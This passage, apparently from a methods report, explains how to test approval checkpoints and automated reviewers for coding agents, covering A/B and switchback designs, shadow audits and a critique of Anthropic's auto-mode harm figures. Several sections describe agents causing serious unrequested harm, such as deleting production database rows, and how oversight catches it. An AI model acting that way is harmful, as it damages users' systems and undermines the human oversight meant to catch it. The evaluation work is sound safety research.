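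It is also hard to pick the best of several designs from one result each. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods that improve an agent by rewriting its instructions or its stored notes. They calculated how often a table with one result per method would identify the best of four. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark, it would do so only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. The highest score is also likely to be too high, because a lucky result is more likely to win. An evaluator who picks the best of four approval screens should therefore test the winner again on new tasks and report only the second result.

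Jarmak shows that a lead can nearly disappear on a retest. One configuration of a coding agent scored 0.054 higher than another on a group of five tasks, largely because of a 0.300 lead on one of them. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they become significant also produces false positives. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, a worthless checkpoint has a 14% chance of showing a significant effect at least once, and with ten checks, a 19% chance.

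The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of tasks in advance and testing only at the end. If stopping early would save a lot of money, the evaluator can plan one earlier check with a much stricter threshold. Under a rule published by the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming in 1979, the significance level is about 0.5% for a check at the halfway point and 4.8% for the final test. In the example, the halfway point comes after about 275 tasks, and stopping there because the checkpoint has a very large effect could save the evaluator $5,500.

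## Testing a checkpoint in live use

Even a large enough laboratory experiment can give the wrong answer for real users, because its recruits, planted actions and simulations differ from real users and their ordinary work. People also adapt to a checkpoint they use for months, for example by writing looser instructions or letting the agent run more commands without asking for approval.

A live test can measure these effects, but it measures rare harm poorly. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe how they tested the automated reviewer in Cursor, a coding tool. They labelled actions from about 12 hours of colleagues' sessions, but had to invent cases of stolen secrets and damaged production data because the worst cases rarely occur in normal use.

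### What an A/B test offers

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or to a changed one, then compares the results. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft each run more than 20,000 such tests a year. About two thirds of the ideas tested fail to improve what they were meant to improve, so even a checkpoint that sounds obviously useful is worth testing.

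These companies calculate over 1,000 metrics per test, and some will improve by chance, so they agree beforehand on one or a few main measures. For a checkpoint, the main measure could be the net value per task. Guardrail metrics are measures that the change must not make worse, such as the number of crashes. The software starts the test with a small share of users, checks the metrics about every 15 minutes, and stops the test if one gets much worse. Stopping the test limits the damage from a common fault, but it comes too late to prevent harm such as a deleted database.

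Random assignment can also fail without anyone noticing. In one example from Kohavi and colleagues, a test meant to split users equally has 821,588 in one arm and 815,482 in the other. Chance would produce a gap that large about twice in a million tests, so the company should discard the result. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, found signs of faulty assignment that may have affected 7,004 headline tests by the website Upworthy, 22% of their archive. In a checkpoint test, users who give up at a prompt could close the program before it sends its log, which would make the numbers unequal and remove some of the worst sessions from the checkpoint arm.

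Another safeguard is an A/A test, which compares two identical arms. At the 5% significance level, about 5% of such comparisons should show a significant difference. If many more do, the analysis is wrong, perhaps because it treats a user's 50 sessions as if they came from 50 people.

Earlier behaviour can make the comparison more precise. A method called CUPED (controlled experiments using pre-experiment data) replaces each user's score Y with

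Y − θ × (X − average X).

Here X is the user's score before the test, and θ is how much Y tends to rise when X is one point higher. If X and Y have a correlation of ρ, the new variance is 1 − ρ² times the old one. With ρ = 0.7, the company needs about half as many users. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (Guo and Deng, 2015) reports that CUPED cut the variance of searches per user by 40–50% at Microsoft. CUPED helps little with critical harms, because almost every user's count before the test is zero.

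Many sessions never reach a checkpoint, and including them dilutes the checkpoint's measured effect. If one session in five reaches an approval step, a test that analyses only those sessions needs about a fifth as many sessions in total. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends including everyone who reached this point, even users whose app failed to load the change.

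This restriction is fair only if the checkpoint doesn't affect who reaches that point. Users who know that nobody will review the agent may give it safer tasks, so fewer of them would get there. Comparing how many users reach that point in each arm can reveal this effect. If it does, the evaluator should analyse everyone assigned.

### Prompts, sessions, users or teams

| What the company randomises | What it can measure | What can leak between the arms |
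|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The value of one stop | Earlier decisions in the same run |
| Sessions | The effect within one piece of work | Habits and skills from earlier sessions |
| Users | The effect of habits that build up over weeks | Shared code and colleagues' advice |
| Teams | The effect of changing the product for everyone | Less, but there are fewer units to compare |

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes tests at Meta of software that suggests who should review a code change. Some tests assigned each engineer to one version of the software. Others assigned each code change to a version, so the same engineer could see both. Assigning by code change suits a suggestion whose effect ends with that change. Approval prompts have a more lasting effect because, as Wu and colleagues note, people pay less attention to repeated warnings. Someone who gets prompts in half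 of their sessions may read them more carefully than someone who gets them in every session, and a test that assigned prompts by session would then overstate the catch rate.

Assigning users to arms avoids this problem, but users who share code can still affect each other's results. In a hypothetical company, the mistakes of each developer's agent waste four hours a week without a checkpoint and two with it. Half of the lost time falls on the developer and half on colleagues, who may be in either arm. Developers without the checkpoint lose two hours to their own agent's mistakes and 1.5 to those of other people's agents. Developers with it lose one hour to their own agent's mistakes and the same 1.5 to others'. The measured difference is one hour per developer, although giving everyone the checkpoint would save two.

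Habits can also spread between colleagues, so a user in one arm could easily learn a shortcut from someone in the other. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers who could use GitHub's agent, Copilot CLI. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager already used it than if none did. The engineers may have copied each other, or similar people may simply work together.

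Assigning whole teams reduces these leaks but makes the result less precise. Offer-Westort and Dimmery (2021) examine the same trade-off for Facebook videos that compete for one user's bandwidth, in *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference*. In their example, two new settings would improve videos by 0.50 and 0.75 if everyone had them, but mixing the settings within a session gives estimates of 0.40 and 0.85. They find that mostly uniform groups with a little mixing can have the smallest total error, since a large gain in precision may outweigh a small bias.

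According to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021), companies testing business products usually have to assign whole customer accounts, because everyone under one contract must have the same features. Where teams overlap, an evaluator could group developers who often review each other's code. In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly group users of the video platform Kuaishou who follow and message each other, limit the size of each group, and use earlier behaviour to regain precision.

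### Four groups over two periods

Guo and Deng's repeated design randomly assigns users to four groups, which cover every combination of two conditions over two periods. They recommend periods of at least a week, because people behave differently at weekends. Here is the design for a checkpoint, with invented percentages of tasks that end well:

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without, then without | 70 | 74 |
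| Without, then with | 70 | 84 |
| With, then without | 80 | 78 |
| With, then with | 80 | 81 |

The middle two groups are the ones from the earlier crossover example, where the checkpoint adds 10 points but a carryover of 4 points (78 − 74) lowers the estimate to 8.

People in the last group keep the checkpoint. In week 2, they score only 7 points more than people who never had it, perhaps because they have begun to skim the prompts. Guo and Deng assume in their model that this group would score 84, the same as people who have just started. Evaluators of an approval step shouldn't assume that, and a company that plans to keep the step should care more about the 7 points than the 10.

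Guo and Deng also suggest dropping the carryover from the model if it isn't statistically significant. That resembles Grizzle's two-stage procedure, where a preliminary test chooses the analysis, so it is safer to keep the carryover in. But the experiment may then need more users. In one of Guo and Deng's real experiments, a crossover design needed 30–40% fewer users than an ordinary test for most metrics, and up to two thirds fewer for one. The four-group design with carryover needed more users than the ordinary test for one metric.

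Dropouts can bias this design, as they can bias a crossover trial. In a simulation where less active users were absent more often and responded less to the change, a standard statistical model estimated an effect of about 7.2 when the true effect was 6.6. Guo and Deng's method gave an estimate close to the true effect because it also models whether each user appears.

They also advise against switching users back and forth when a change is very noticeable, as approval prompts often are.

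### Switching a whole team on and off

If a company has only one team, or its teams all share the same code, it can run a switchback test, in which everyone has the checkpoint in some periods and nobody has it in others, in random order. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a taxi app that tests a new pricing method. Giving the new prices to only some drivers would affect the other drivers' business, so the company changes the prices for the whole city at once.

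The condition of the code can carry over from one period to the next. A week of careful reviews leaves fewer faults in the code, so the agent may do unusually well on the first day without the checkpoint. After a week without reviews, the code has more faults when the checkpoint returns. Both effects make the checkpoint look less useful than it is.

Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, recommend discarding the results just after each switch. They show that when carryover fades steadily, a standard switchback test must run about eight times as long to halve its error, but only a little more than four times as long if the discarded periods are well chosen. If a team switches at most once a week, the evaluator can drop each Monday and keep 80% of the working days, but if it switches daily, dropping the first day after each switch would discard all the data.

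Xiong and Chin (2024) explain in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* that switching less often reduces the bias from carryover but makes the result less precise. They used earlier data from a ride-sharing company to balance bias and precision, which lowered the mean squared error by 33% compared with the company's usual design. A team that switches weekly for 20 weeks has only 20 periods to compare. The result also describes only those weeks, so a test during a quiet December may be a poor guide to the month before a big release.

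### Keeping severe harm out of the experiment

A company that now reviews every action can test the checkpoint by skipping prompts at random, but only for actions it can undo, such as edits to files with saved earlier versions. An evaluator shouldn't remove the approval step from a bank transfer for a test. The result holds only for the kinds of actions tested. In the severity example, critical harms made up 86% of the checkpoint's benefit, and this test would miss nearly all of that share.

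For irreversible actions, the company can leave the existing safeguard in charge and record what another one would have decided. For example, a person still approves every transfer while the software logs whether it would have approved it. This shows where their decisions differ without adding risk. It doesn't show how a run would have continued after a different decision, so the evaluator needs to continue saved copies of the disputed runs under each decision. Asking people for decisions that have no effect is less reliable, because they may read less carefully.

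A company that already approves actions automatically can send a random share of them to a person before they run. Every action then gets at least as much checking as before. Suppose software approves 100,000 actions a month and the company sends 2,000 of them to a reviewer (all numbers invented). The reviewer refuses 12, and an investigation finds that eight were harmful and four were legitimate. Each reviewed action represents 50, so reviewing everything would stop an estimated

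8 × 50 = 400 harmful actions and 4 × 50 = 200 legitimate ones.

If each harmful action costs €200, each false alarm €20 and each reading €0.50, reviewing everything would be worth

€80,000 − €4,000 − €50,000 = €26,000 a month.

But eight cases are very few. The 95% interval for the number of harmful actions stopped is about 170 to 790, which puts the net value between about −€19,000 and +€104,000, even if the number of false alarms is exact. The company could narrow this range by continuing the audit for several months or oversampling the actions that the software rates as risky.

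The estimate of 400 includes only the harmful actions that reviewers would notice. If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, there are about 2,900 a month. People who review 2,000 actions may be more alert than people who review 100,000, so a full review would probably catch fewer than 400.

Comparing the outcomes of audited and unaudited tasks would capture the effects of what the agent does after a refusal, but the audit is too small to detect a difference reliably. Stopping eight harmful actions in 2,000 tasks can lower the failure rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. If 5% of tasks fail, the standard error of the audited group's failure rate is about 0.5 points. Branching the 12 refused cases would be more informative.

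### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, serious unrequested harm was more common under manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode, Claude Code's automated check (2.4%). The sample included only accounts that allow the company to use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or more for severity, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious.

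Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't say how many sessions there were or what share of each mode was flagged. The same percentages could arise with equally frequent harm:

| Invented numbers | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
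| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode sessions might attract more flags for minor problems because the agent does more in each one. Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If the safety systems instead flagged auto mode sessions less often, the true gap would be larger than the published one. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level, but unequal flagging could cause that too.

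A more obvious problem is that users choose the mode. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production systems and checks each action by hand. Anthropic recommends manual review for risky changes to production. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of the flagged manual sessions involved production systems, compared with 10% in auto mode. If serious harm occurred in 20% of production sessions and 0.45% of the others in either mode, the totals would again be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic could test this explanation by publishing separate figures for production work.

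Users' experience may also differ between the modes. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose with experience. Experienced users may write clearer instructions and so have fewer accidents in any mode.

Restricting the sample to accounts that share their data is less likely to explain the gap, because the restriction applies to both modes. But companies with the most sensitive code may be the least willing to share data, so the result may not hold for them.

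It is also unclear how the grading model treated approved actions. If it counted a click on "approve" as an explicit request, it would have excluded some of the harm that manual review let through, and the true gap would be larger. If a session's mode was identifiable, it could have influenced the grades. Even random errors matter when rates are this low. If the model wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions, most of auto mode's 2.4% would be mistakes. Anthropic could hide the mode from the grader and have people check a random sample of sessions from each group.

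The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's controlled trial but is weak evidence of how much harm the mode prevents in real use, because the groups could differ this much even if the mode had no effect.

### What 25% more pull requests means

Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes that a team reviews and merges). Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether the comparison is with other users or with the same users' earlier work.

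If a study compares developers who turned on auto mode with those who didn't, the first group may already have been busier. In Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study, engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. If a study instead compares users with their own past, a new project or a better model could explain any increase in output.

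Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied a similar question much more carefully. They used the output of engineers who never used Claude Code or Copilot CLI to predict how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without these tools. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). When the researchers pretended that adoption had begun three months earlier, they found a change of −1.1% (−10.6% to 8.6%), so the method didn't produce a gain where none should exist. The 24% measures the effect of using a command-line agent at all, not of removing its approval prompts, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's 25%.

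Even this method can't rule out that engineers started using the agent just as their work picked up. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its study of Claude Code. The study tested false adoption dates and adjusted for developers' earlier work, but the paper says a causal claim would need an outside reason for adoption, such as a regional launch or an eligibility cutoff.

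Changes to default settings come close to providing a randomized comparison. When auto mode became the default on the Team plan in August 2026, Enterprise customers at first still had to turn it on. An evaluator could compare how output changed on the two plans over the same weeks. Cursor made its automated reviewer the default only for new users, so an evaluator could also compare people who joined just before the launch with those who joined just after. Neither comparison is random, but both depend less on who wanted the feature than a comparison between users who chose to turn it on and users who didn't.

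Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that counting them rewards small, frequent changes and may miss a loss of quality. An agent that splits one change into two doubles the count without doing more work.

### A randomised version

Anthropic could randomly choose which Team accounts start in auto mode and which start with manual approval, while letting users switch. Actions that could cause irreversible damage would get the strongest available checks in both groups. Graders who don't know the mode would review a random sample of all sessions, and the main measure would be cases of serious unrequested harm per 1,000 sessions. To measure output, Anthropic could count pull requests still in use a month later.

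Letting users switch matters because a strict assignment would drive some of them away. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in a randomised study of how much AI speeds up developers. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR also couldn't reliably measure time per task for people who ran several agents at once, and an evaluator timing interruptions would have the same difficulty.

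The evaluator should compare the accounts by the mode they started in, even if they switched. Suppose 80% of the accounts that start in auto mode stay there, and 30% of the others switch to it. The share of accounts in auto mode then differs by only 50 percentage points between the groups, so the measured difference in outcomes is about half the full effect.

This makes the test much larger. Suppose serious harm occurs in 1 of 1,000 manual sessions and 0.5 of 1,000 auto mode sessions (invented rates). A test in which nobody switched would need about 47,000 sessions per group for 80% power. With this much switching, it would need about 182,000 per group, and even more because sessions from the same account resemble each other. That is far too many for a laboratory but may be feasible for a widely used product, if a model grades the sessions and people check a random sample of its grades.

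A company that has decided to change the default can still keep a random 5% of accounts on the old setting for a few months. That would show whether the early results last once people are used to working without prompts.
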